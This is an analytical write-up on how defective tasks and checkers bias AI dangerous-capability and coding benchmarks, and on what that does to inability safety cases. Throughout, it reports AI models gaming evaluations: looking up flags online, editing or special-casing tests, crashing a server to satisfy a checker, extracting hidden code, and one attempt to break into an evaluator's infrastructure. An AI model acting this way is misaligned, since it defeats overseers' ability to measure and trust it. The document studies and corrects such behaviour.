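A long task can be impossible to finish even if almost all of its steps work. If each step of a 32-step cyber range has an independent 1% chance of being impossible, the range has a 27.5% chance (1 − 0.99³²) of containing at least one impossible step. To keep the overall risk below 5%, testers would have to reduce the risk at each step to about 0.16%.

The 1% is illustrative, and the calculation is relevant only to ranges that nobody has finished, which excludes AISI's "The Last Ones". It also assumes that a faulty step can't be bypassed and that faults are independent. If faults were shared, faulty steps would tend to cluster in the same ranges, making the overall risk lower than 27.5%.

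Intermittent faults are less serious than a permanently impossible step, which stops even a perfect model every time. If each step of a 32-step task works in 99% of runs and fails at random in the rest, a perfect model still has a 72.5% chance of finishing on each attempt, and it would almost certainly finish at least once in ten attempts.

Partial credit can reveal some of what an impossible step would otherwise hide. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how "The Last Ones" groups the 32 steps of its range into nine milestones and scores models by how many they reach. If step 20 of such a range were impossible, a capable model would still get credit for the earlier milestones, so it would score higher than a model that got stuck at step two. But the score would not show whether the model could do steps 21 to 32. If one step chosen at random were impossible,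 even a perfect model would complete only 15.5 of the 32 steps on average.

Testers can learn about the later steps by starting the model partway through, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Testers using the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, do this for each milestone and multiply the success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. With five milestones at 80% each, the estimate is 33%. If one of the five is unsolvable, its recorded rate is zero, so the estimate is also zero, however capable the model is on the other four. The separate rates are therefore more informative than the final estimate.

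The method can underestimate ability even when the tasks have no defects. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested it on ten tasks, using 100 runs per milestone and 100 runs of each full task. When they graded full runs only on the final answer, the true success rate was outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten tasks. Agents often reached the right answer without completing every milestone in the expected order. When the researchers required them to follow that order, the true rate was outside the interval for only one task.

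When a model fails every milestone, a single defect can greatly weaken the resulting safety claim. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and ten failures at each. At 97.5% confidence, its formula allows an agent 169 real-world attempts before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone, and each failure sends the agent back to the start.

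That result holds only if the agent is no more likely to pass each milestone in the real world than in the test. A broken milestone can violate this condition, because the agent always fails it in the test, though the same step may be easy in reality. If one of the four milestones is broken, its ten failures provide no evidence, and the same formula applied to the other three allows only nine attempts.

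## Checkers that accept wrong work, and whether the errors cancel

Defects can also make a model look more capable than it is. Some checkers accept wrong work, and some environments leave the answer where the model can find it. If these false passes are about as common as false failures, the errors might cancel, and a suite with many defects could still give roughly the right score. If false passes are more common, the score will overstate the danger.

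*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assesses ten popular suites, including Cybench, against a checklist of good practice. In seven suites the checker could misjudge the result, and in seven a model could pass tasks without the intended skill or fail them despite having it. Most of the errors measured in the paper raise scores.

| Suite | Defect | Effect on the score |
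|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | Doing nothing counts as success on tasks the agent should refuse | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input's numbers but not its shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Checker looks for a command in a log, not for its effect | 32.5 points too high |
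| WebArena | Checker accepts irrelevant or empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The first two figures are what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw, not what ordinary agents gained from it. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on τ-bench Airline, which is lower than the score of an agent that did nothing. The OSWorld figure may also be too large. Thirteen of 46 is 28%, so the agent would have lost 28 points only if it could have passed all the broken tasks.

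CVE-Bench is the closest of these suites to a dangerous-capability test, because its tasks are attacks on websites with known vulnerabilities. In one kind of attack, the attacker guesses something about the contents of the site's database, sends the database a command to pause if the guess is right, and checks for a delay. The checker only looked for the pause command in the database's log, where the command appears even if the database never ran it.

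Coding suites have the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%). Some of those rejections could be mistakes, since a stricter test may require something the issue didn't specify. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) guards against this when tightening the tests in another coding suite. It keeps a new test only if the test accepts the reference solution and every model solution that reviewers had not judged wrong.

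### Look-ups and crashed servers in cyber tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, searched its old test logs for cheating. Three language models read each transcript, along with a list of known tricks, the recorded score and the intended solution. Each rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that the tested model had cheated. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) reports only detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked each case in which cheating appeared to have worked.

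On the 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for the flag's opening letters, and submitted the result. No other model succeeded this way. Many also tried to guess flags from clues in the instructions, but no guess was right.

Hamin and Edelman reported for CAISI that models solved at least 0.3% of Cybench runs by looking up the answer, though the tool may have missed some cases. That would barely change an average over all runs. It could matter more if testers count a task as solved after one success in many attempts, because GPT-5's three look-ups could then add as many as three tasks, or 7.5 percentage points, to its score.

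CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that the instructions did not prohibit looking up flags or walkthroughs. The models may not have broken any stated rule, but their passes are still weak evidence that they could break into a system without a published walkthrough. CAISI now restricts internet access in cyber tests to software installation and approved sites. It also warns that overly strict rules can block legitimate methods and so hide ability.

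False passes were more common on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where they made up at least 4.8% of runs. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The run passed because the checker tested only whether the server had stopped responding.

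Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes no successful cheating remains in those results.

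In one of AISI's cases, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, but it shows how a defect that should cause a false failure can lead to a false pass.

### Three time horizons for one model

The size of the upward error can depend on how testers score cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

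| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may just have found an easier way to pass. This rule may therefore replace an overestimate of the model's ability with an underestimate.

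Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* similarly gives zero to a run in which the agent finds the solution online. This makes sense for a leaderboard, which should not reward cheating, but in a dangerous-capability test a zero for cheating is not evidence that the model lacks the skill. The cheating may even be evidence of a different dangerous skill, since extracting hidden code from a test environment is a kind of hacking.

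METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of the three horizons.

### How a score can exceed its ceiling

SWE-bench Pro combines false passes and false failures in one score. The best score, 80.3%, exceeds the 70% ceiling described earlier, so the model that achieved it must have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken.

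The counts show how many. A score of 80.3% is 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the suite, or 219 tasks, is broken, 512 tasks are sound, so even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass another 75. That is 34% of the broken ones, and the share is higher if the model failed any sound tasks. The weighted average from the previous section gives the possible combinations:

| Success on sound tasks | Pass rate on broken tasks | Error in the 80.3% score |
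|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 20 points too low |
| 90% | 58% | 10 points too low |
| 80% | 80% | none |
| 72% | 100% | 8 points too high |

About 30% of the tasks are broken, but this score could be at most 20 points too low, and it could be too high.

Weak tests can explain only some of these passes. The agent review in OpenAI's audit found 200 broken tasks, about 30 of which had tests that checked too little. The best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200, so at least 26 of those passes were on tasks with other defects, such as overly strict tests or missing details. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, about 69 of them with weak tests, which implies at least 36 passes on tasks with other defects.

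A model may pass by guessing a missing detail or remembering the original fix, but it may also find the fix during the test. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested* attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's run of Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own scaffold. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of passes that models had not earned, lists violations by Fable 5 on 36 of 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks. That rate can't be applied to the 80.3%, because the sample is small and the set-up may have differed from Anthropic's, but it is high enough to make cheating a serious possibility.

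A later repair suggests that defects also made models look less capable than they were. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks and blocked ways for agents to look up solutions during a run. The strongest systems now solve almost every task. If Fable 5 could have done so too, its true success rate was near the top of the table, and the old score was almost 20 points too low. But these systems may be stronger than Fable 5, and they may remember fixes that were public before their training.

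### Tasks made impossible on purpose

When a model passes an ordinary test, it is hard to tell whether it did the work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using coding tasks that a model can pass only by violating the instructions. It takes sound tasks and changes their tests to contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test may require it to classify 7 as not prime.

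The "one-off" version of a task has one test that expects a wrong result, and the "conflicting" version has tests that expect both the right result and a wrong one. A language model wrote the alterations. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran the original fix and an empty change against each altered test and dropped any alteration that either one passed, which left 349 tasks in each version.

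The instructions told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Models edited the tests or wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. Some made an object compare as equal to anything. On short programming problems from another suite, LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

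The high rates depended on access to the tests, which the models could read and edit. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. Most dangerous-capability suites keep their checkers hidden, so a contradictory task there will usually produce a false failure. SWE-bench Pro's tests were also hidden, but its defective tasks often left out details, which a model can guess or remember.

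Instructions also made a large difference. When GPT-5 was able to end the run and ask for human help, its pass rate on conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%. If a tenth of a suite's tasks were like these, adding that option would lower the overall score by 4.5 points without any change in the model's ability.

### Whether the errors cancel

On some suites, the two kinds of error might roughly balance. Suppose an agent scores 75% on SWE-bench Verified. If a fifth of its passes are wrong, as *SWE-ABS* found on average, false passes add 15 points. If all 82 of the tasks that OpenAI judged flawed cause false failures, they subtract about 16. The 16 is probably too high, because models do pass some of those tasks, but the objection is still plausible for an overall score.

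However, an inability argument depends on more than the overall score. In the invented example below, the checker wrongly passes eight easy tasks and wrongly fails eight hard ones.

| | 80 easier tasks | 20 hardest tasks | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can do | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 76% |
| Tasks recorded as passed | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76% |

The overall score is exactly right, but the model appears to solve a fifth of the hardest tasks when it can solve three-fifths. If the developer's threshold is half of the hardest tasks, the test wrongly places the model below it.

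The evidence on whether real errors follow this pattern is mixed. The Terminal-Bench audits found that unsolvable tasks are more common among those that no model passes. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because even cheating requires some understanding of the code. Both findings fit the pattern, but METR lost much of its data on long tasks because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, so false passes can also be concentrated among the hardest tasks. Those false passes could offset some false failures, but they would offset the right number only by luck.

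The errors also differ between models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* lists violations on 71 of 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and on none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat. A suite whose errors happen to cancel out for one model may therefore understate the next model's capability. If a new model is equally capable but cheats less, it will score lower, and a developer could mistake this for lower capability.

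Testers' corrections probably shift the balance further towards underestimation. AISI and METR look for cheating in runs that passed, which removes false passes. If they don't examine failed runs as closely, false failures stay in the score. Their reviews may catch some false failures too, since CAISI notes that reading transcripts also reveals faulty tools and tasks. But a tester who removes only false passes can't rely on the two kinds of error to cancel, even if they did before the review.

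### The costs of each error

Even if the two errors were equally frequent, one might be more serious than the other. A missed capability can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while a false alarm leads it to add safeguards that the model doesn't need. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is capable exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. In the earlier example, one failure on a task that might be unsolvable left a 27% chance that the model was capable, so the developer should still add them.

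The ten-to-one ratio is an assumption, and false alarms can do considerable harm. Strict limits on a model's cyber abilities also keep those abilities from people who would use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A delayed release can lose a developer customers. If testers repeatedly warn of dangers that turn out to be false passes, developers and governments may take the next warning less seriously, even if it is correct. OpenAI writes that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases and affect research priorities, which is true whether the flaws overstate or understate a model's abilities.

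These problems are a good reason to remove false passes rather than keep them as an unofficial safety margin. A developer can usually relax an unnecessary safeguard after a better test, but may be unable to undo harm from a model it has already released. That favours caution when the evidence is unclear, but testers can add caution openly by setting a lower threshold. A lenient checker instead gives the most extra credit to the models that cheat most, and none to a capable model that honestly reports being stuck.

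## Finding out why no model solves a task

An all-fail task is one that no tested model has passed without cheating. It may be very hard or impossible, and the score is zero either way. Running the same models again rarely shows which it is, so testers have to examine the task and the failed runs. They can start with checks that take almost no effort, then move on to ones that take a person's time.

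### Six checks

The simplest check, described earlier, is to run the reference solution in the environment the models had. It is especially good at catching tasks that used to work but no longer do. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 had drifted, meaning that a software package, website or other outside resource had changed after the suite's release. Every case of drift broke the reference solution, but cheaper AI models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which ones had drifted.

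A task may still be solvable when its reference solution fails, because another solution might work. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents on computers with strict security rules, which can block the reference solution. When that happens, the researchers try to write a new solution that obeys the rules, and they count the task as solvable if either solution passes.

Testers can also submit an empty solution to see whether the checker gives credit for no work, as it did on some τ-bench Airline tasks. This test is less informative when every model fails the task, because the checker has usually already rejected the models' work. It is still useful if the models' attempts crashed before grading, because then nobody has seen the checker reject anything.

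Running these two solutions does not show whether the instructions are complete. To check that, someone who didn't write the task has to try solving it from the model's instructions with the model's tools, as METR's testers generally do. They also need the model's restrictions, since a person who can open an image could solve a task that is impossible in a text-only harness. If the person fails, the task may be broken or just hard. Showing them the reference solution afterwards can help tell which, because they can say whether the instructions gave them any way to reach it.

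The next step is to count the runs that ended in an infrastructure failure, such as a crashed container or an error from the model's provider. Buchanan and colleagues set aside roughly 27% of their runs for reasons like these. Even without crashes, how testers configure the infrastructure can change coding scores by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

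Failures caused by time limits need to be counted separately. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed runs ran out of time, though the share ranged from 18% in one harness to 68% in another. When Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the original limit, few runs timed out except those of small models. More time would therefore not have prevented most of the remaining failures, but this doesn't show whether the tasks were hard or broken. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers later ran the tasks with ample time and memory, then set limits that did not affect the scores.

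The logs of failed runs can reveal correct answers that the checker marked wrong. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. An AI judge then read the runs of four agent set-ups to see why they had failed. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the earlier review had missed. In one task, from a security tool called vuls, the instructions were to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The reference solution removes the ".app" ending, a step missing from the instructions.

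Testers can catch a checker like that before it grades a model by testing it on a second correct solution that differs from the reference. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing and auditing checkers, applied this idea to MCP-Atlas, a suite whose official checker is a language model. The checker rejected a correct answer on 47 of the 500 audited tasks when only the wording changed, and on 72 it gave different verdicts on identical input.

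Correcting an overly strict checker can greatly raise a task's pass rate. When Buchanan and colleagues changed only the tests of a task called polyglot-c-py, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. No agent had passed sam-cell-seg, but after changes to its instructions and tests, 53% of attempts passed. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), by the builders of Terminal-Bench, notes that a task sometimes goes from very hard to very easy once someone fixes a bug in it. A checker corrected to accept a second valid solution might still reject a third.

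### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

The most detailed study of all-fail tasks is an audit of Terminal-Bench 3 that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues published in September 2026. They worked from a frozen record of how contributors and reviewers built the suite. The record covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, which cost about $106,000 in AI use.

Of these trials, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents. In another 4,668, the prompt told the agent to pass by any available means, which reveals which invalid solutions the checker accepts. The rest were 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 1,309 empty submissions.

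The auditors checked each of the 125 all-fail tasks against the rows below in order and stopped at the first one that applied.

| Finding | Outcome | Tasks | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 | Repair the task |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 | Fix the environment |
| A saved file shows that a run defeated the checker without doing the task | Passable only by bypassing the checker | 4 | Redesign or exclude |
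| The reference solution ran at least once and always passed | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 | Keep as evidence |
| None of the above | Uncertified | 21 | Leave unresolved |

Two tasks with a pass rate of 0% show how different the causes can be. On iron-codex, agents failed all 33 trials, although the reference solution passed and infrastructure was not the main cause of failure. The median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output, so the agents evidently had the chance to work on the task. On pipeline-tied-weights, infrastructure failures stopped every ordinary attempt before any real work. Only the iron-codex result is evidence about what the agents can do, and even there, they may have spent much of their effort installing software rather than working on the intended problem.

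The 21 uncertified tasks may be sound. Judging by the audit's counts, none of them had a recorded passing run of its reference solution, but that doesn't show they are broken. If they turned out like the other 104 tasks, about 16 of them would join the 78 candidates, and about a quarter of the 125 zeros would be poor evidence about the models.

A task may still be a fair test of honest work even if agents can bypass its checker, because a checker that accepts wrong solutions can also accept correct ones. Judging by the counts, however, only one of the four tasks in this group had a recorded passing reference run, so there is no proof in the record that an honest solution would pass the other three.

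Certification is also a fairly weak guarantee. Of the 78 candidates, 25 had two or more recorded runs of the reference solution, and 53 had only one. A single run would have a 50% chance of passing even if the task's environment worked only half the time.

A more serious limitation is that other correct solutions can fail even when the reference solution passes, and the screen does not check for this. The scikit-learn task described earlier has a hidden test that requires the exact wording of a warning. If every model had failed that task, it would have counted as a certified-unsolved candidate.

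Some of the audit's labels also depend on AI judges. On 53 contested trials, a panel of judges was unanimous 48 times, but its majority matched the labels assigned by hand only 41 times (77%). The overall result still seems fairly stable, because moving the threshold for infrastructure failures changed the labels of only one to three tasks, and a deliberate attempt to overturn 12 selected labels changed none of them.

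These rates cover the 639 tasks, including many that reviewers rejected, so they do not describe the finished Terminal-Bench 3.0. The first release has 74 tasks, and Terminal-Bench reports that the best models solve about 34% of them.

Applying the rates to dangerous-capability suites would be an even bigger mistake, because the way contributors and reviewers chose the tasks behind them probably affected how many were broken. The Terminal-Bench call for contributions asked for tasks "well beyond the current frontier" of model ability, and reviewers rejected more proposals for being too easy than for any other reason. A defect can make an easy task look difficult enough to submit. The average pass rate was 17% for proposals rejected as ambiguous, 18% for those rejected as broken or unreliable, and 64% for those rejected as too easy.

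The share of broken tasks in a dangerous-capability suite could be higher or lower than in this audit, and its testers would have to run the checks themselves to find out. Most public cyber tasks come from competitions in which people had already tried them, so they may have started with fewer defects. But many need live servers, which are a common source of defects. A company's private suite has its own authors and review process, which could also affect the share.

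### Log review and the airline case

Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent received, what it did and what it produced. They advise reviewers to start with a specific question and check that the logs contain enough information to answer it. They then recommend writing explicit rules for labelling the runs, comparing an AI judge's labels with people's, and checking how the labels relate to the results. For example, if cheating attempts occur only in failed runs, they cannot have inflated the score.

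Reviewers working from incomplete logs can miss successful runs that were scored as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmark suites had scored as failures. The agents were operating websites and desktop software, so much of the evidence was in screenshots. With the screenshots, two AI judges found 14 and 10 runs in which the checker had rejected successful work, compared with 8 and 6 without them.

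The clearest measurement of what log review can uncover comes from τ-Bench Airline, where the agent plays a customer-service worker. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy.

Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by agents built on 13 models. They looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. The second pattern suggests the task is broken, because ordinary difficulty should affect weak agents most. Two AI judges compared the logs of failed runs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

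They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, including 20 of these 25.

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, average pass∧5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five independent runs at a task, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure had therefore understated the agents' reliability on sound tasks by 48%. This measure of reliability is much stricter than an ordinary pass rate. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run would succeed in all five only 33% of the time. These numbers do not show how much the ordinary pass rate changed.

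The researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so 40.0% does not measure how the agents would have scored on a corrected version of the whole suite. The two averages imply that pass∧5 on the faulty half was about 1.6%. Some of those tasks may also have been hard, especially since the search began with tasks that agents rarely passed.

### Auditing only the failures

Reviewers who look only at failures can find false failures but not false passes, so their corrections can only raise the score. Suppose a checker records that an agent passed 60 of 100 tasks, but four of the passes and four of the failures are wrong. The errors cancel, so the recorded 60% is correct, but an audit of the failures alone would raise it to 64%.

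Four in 40 is close to the rate Dong and colleagues found. In their sample, the checker had rejected successful work in 10.7% of the recorded failures. Another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. Together these make 15.3% after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. They point out that their audit cannot estimate the number of false passes, because they sampled only failures.

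The airline study has the same bias. Its AI judges had instructions to stop if a run had not failed, so they would not have flagged a task for accepting wrong work. If the 25 tasks that the researchers kept include any that reward doing nothing, the corrected 40.0% could be too high.

Besides causing false alarms, this bias distorts comparisons between models if testers audit a new model's failures but leave older models' scores unchanged.

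Reviewers can avoid the bias by examining a random sample of passes as well as the failures. After the Terminal-Bench 2.0 repairs, average pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one, though some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on the overfull-hbox task, whose checker had been accepting wrong outputs because a faulty build left it without the correct answer to compare against. *Veritas* also reports that most of the checker defects in its audit made the checkers too lenient.

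Investigators who start with the all-fail tasks can also miss defects, because a defect often lowers a task's pass rate without reducing it to zero. Agents passed the adaptive-rejection-sampler task in 32% of attempts before its repair and 58% afterwards. A search limited to all-fail tasks would have missed it and 24 of the other 27 repaired tasks.

### Tasks that people cannot readily solve

As models improve, testers need tasks that would take an expert days or longer, which are the hardest to get an independent person to attempt. METR, for instance, has no measured human time for most of its longest tasks. Without such an attempt, the main evidence that a task works is its reference solution, whose author had information the models lacked.

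In a cyber task, the author often plants the weakness and then writes the attack, so the reference solution starts from a fact that a solver has to discover. If the reference solution passes, the attack works, but the files and instructions may still not contain enough information for anyone else to find the weakness. A model's failure could then mean either that the search was too hard for it or that the task lacked the information it needed.

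A partial remedy is a ladder of hints, which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose but did not test. Testers would choose the hints in advance and add them one at a time, keeping everything else the same. If a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the model may have lacked information rather than ability. If the model needs a large part of the solution, the difficulty is more likely to be real. Testers could also give the same hints to people. If an expert finishes a week-long task after a hint about the hardest step, this shows that the other steps work, and it takes far less time than a full attempt.

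### What stronger models can settle

AI models can review far more tasks than people can, but they make many mistakes. The AI review of Terminal-Bench 2.0 flagged 71.4% of the tasks that were repaired (its recall), and 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were repaired (its precision). That works out at 35 flagged tasks, of which 20 were among the 28 repaired. These figures may be too favourable, because the review had helped to decide which tasks to repair.

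In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks. People judged 23 of these to be faulty, along with two that GPT-5 had missed. Deleting every flagged task would have removed 12 of the 25 sound tasks. Model reviewers are therefore more useful for choosing which tasks people should examine than for deciding which to remove.

People's judgments vary as well. Dong and colleagues had two AI judges and two groups of people review the same 104 runs, including every run on which the AI judges disagreed. The share of failures they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one AI judge to 20.2% for one human group.

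A model's finding is more trustworthy if testers can run something to check it. For *Veritas*, an AI auditor read the checkers' code and wrote solutions meant to expose their defects. The researchers ran the solutions for 70 suspected defects, confirming 36 and refuting two. One solution failed to run, and the other 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment. The auditor was right in 95% of the 38 clear results, although these findings had already survived earlier filtering.

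For some tasks, a model can prove that no solution exists. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write software and prove mathematically that it meets a specification. An agent can instead prove that no program could meet one of the requirements, that the requirements contradict each other, or that the reference program breaks the specification. A computer checks each proof, so testers don't have to trust the agent. But this method needs requirements written in a formal language, and nobody has a formal description of a realistic network attack.

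A stronger model can also show that a task is solvable by solving it without cheating, as happened with the cyber ranges described earlier. This does not show that the task is sound, since the model may have guessed a missing detail. Before its repair, polyglot-c-py had a pass rate of 5%, so it was solvable, but its tests were probably rejecting most correct solutions. If the stronger model fails too, the task may be hard or broken. A developer deciding whether to release the strongest model yet has no stronger one to try.

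## What broken tasks do to inability arguments and threshold judgments

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a new model while some all-fail tasks remain unexplained. How much those tasks matter depends on how the developer's safety argument uses them.

### The cyber template, level by level

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In the template, broad claims are broken into narrower ones until a test result or a document can support each one directly.

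The main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into known kinds of attack, which testers can try, and new kinds, which the developer has to watch for after release. For the known kinds, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the risk is that the model could make an attacker with no technical skills as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

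The developer uses two suites of capture-the-flag challenges as a proxy for this attack, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. It sets a pass mark for each suite, chooses how to run the test (for example, with the model alone or with people working with it) and reports the result.

| Step | What the developer claims | Effect of unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | It has covered the attacks that need the least skill | None |
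| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks can't help with the attack | The claim loses its support |
| Pass mark | The mark matches what an apprentice would score | The mark may be too high |
| Evaluation setting | The set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model | None, unless a set-up lacks a tool that the tasks need |
| Result | The model scored below the pass mark | The score is correct but is weak evidence of inability |
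| Elicitation | Testers brought out the model's full ability | None, because no amount of effort would produce a pass |

If the exploitation suite is broken, the developer can still truthfully report a low score, but it can no longer infer from that score that the model wouldn't help a novice exploit weaknesses. The claim about that risk model then loses its support, as do the broader claim about known attacks and the claim that deployment is acceptably safe. Monitoring for new kinds of attack is unaffected, but it isn't enough to show that deployment is safe, because the argument also depends on the claim about known attacks.

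The error can also affect conclusions about attacks that nobody tested. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. If a broken task made a model fail on an easy attack, developers who reasoned this way would wrongly rule out the harder ones too. But a defect in an easy task is more likely to be noticed, since people and other models have probably tried to solve it.

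Testers can guard against unsolvable tasks by setting the pass mark from human scores on the same test. Suppose a fifth of a suite is unsolvable, an apprentice solves 50% of the sound tasks, and a model solves 55% of them. If real apprentices took the whole test, they would score 40% and the model 44%, so the model would still correctly pass. If experts instead read the tasks and estimated that an apprentice would score 50%, the model would appear to fall short. Goemans and colleagues consider experiments ideal but also accept expert estimates. Even an experiment doesn't protect against a defect that affects only the model.

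Some of the checks in the template could catch broken tasks. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to look for material errors in the evaluation and to see transcripts of individual runs. They also want testers to keep improving the prompts and tools until no spurious failures remain. But testers do this on a separate development set, so it would not reveal a wrong flag in an actual test task.

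Two of the template's assumptions have no evidence behind them. One is that the choice of tasks and the pass mark are the only things about the tasks that need checking. The other is that weak effort and sandbagging are the only key reasons testers might fail to bring out a model's ability. An expert could confirm that a challenge resembles a real attack without noticing that its server is down, so requiring tasks to be strong indicators of real skill may not catch broken ones, even if a developer reads soundness into that requirement. Goemans and colleagues praise capture-the-flag challenges for being easy to grade, since "either the flag is captured or it is not", but Task 59 of InterCode-CTF was just as easy to grade and produced a wrong grade because its flag was outdated.

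### Defeaters

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of an argument. Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters for an inability argument. Two concern the tasks, but neither covers a task that doesn't work. The first is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model is bad at, and the second is that combined scores may not reflect the full range of the model's real-world ability.

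Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to the same template. Under its rules, a defeater that proves correct makes the claim it targets either unsupported or false. If a claim is unsupported, so is every claim above it, up to the top of the argument. If investigators can't determine whether the defeater is correct, the claim remains unsupported.

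The burden of proof is therefore on the developer. The Terminal-Bench 3 audit left 21 all-fail tasks uncertified. Many of them probably work, but by these rules none could support a claim of inability until someone showed that it did. A confirmed defect shows that a task is not a good test. This leaves the claim that the model lacks the skill unsupported, but does not make it false, because a model without the skill would also have failed the task.

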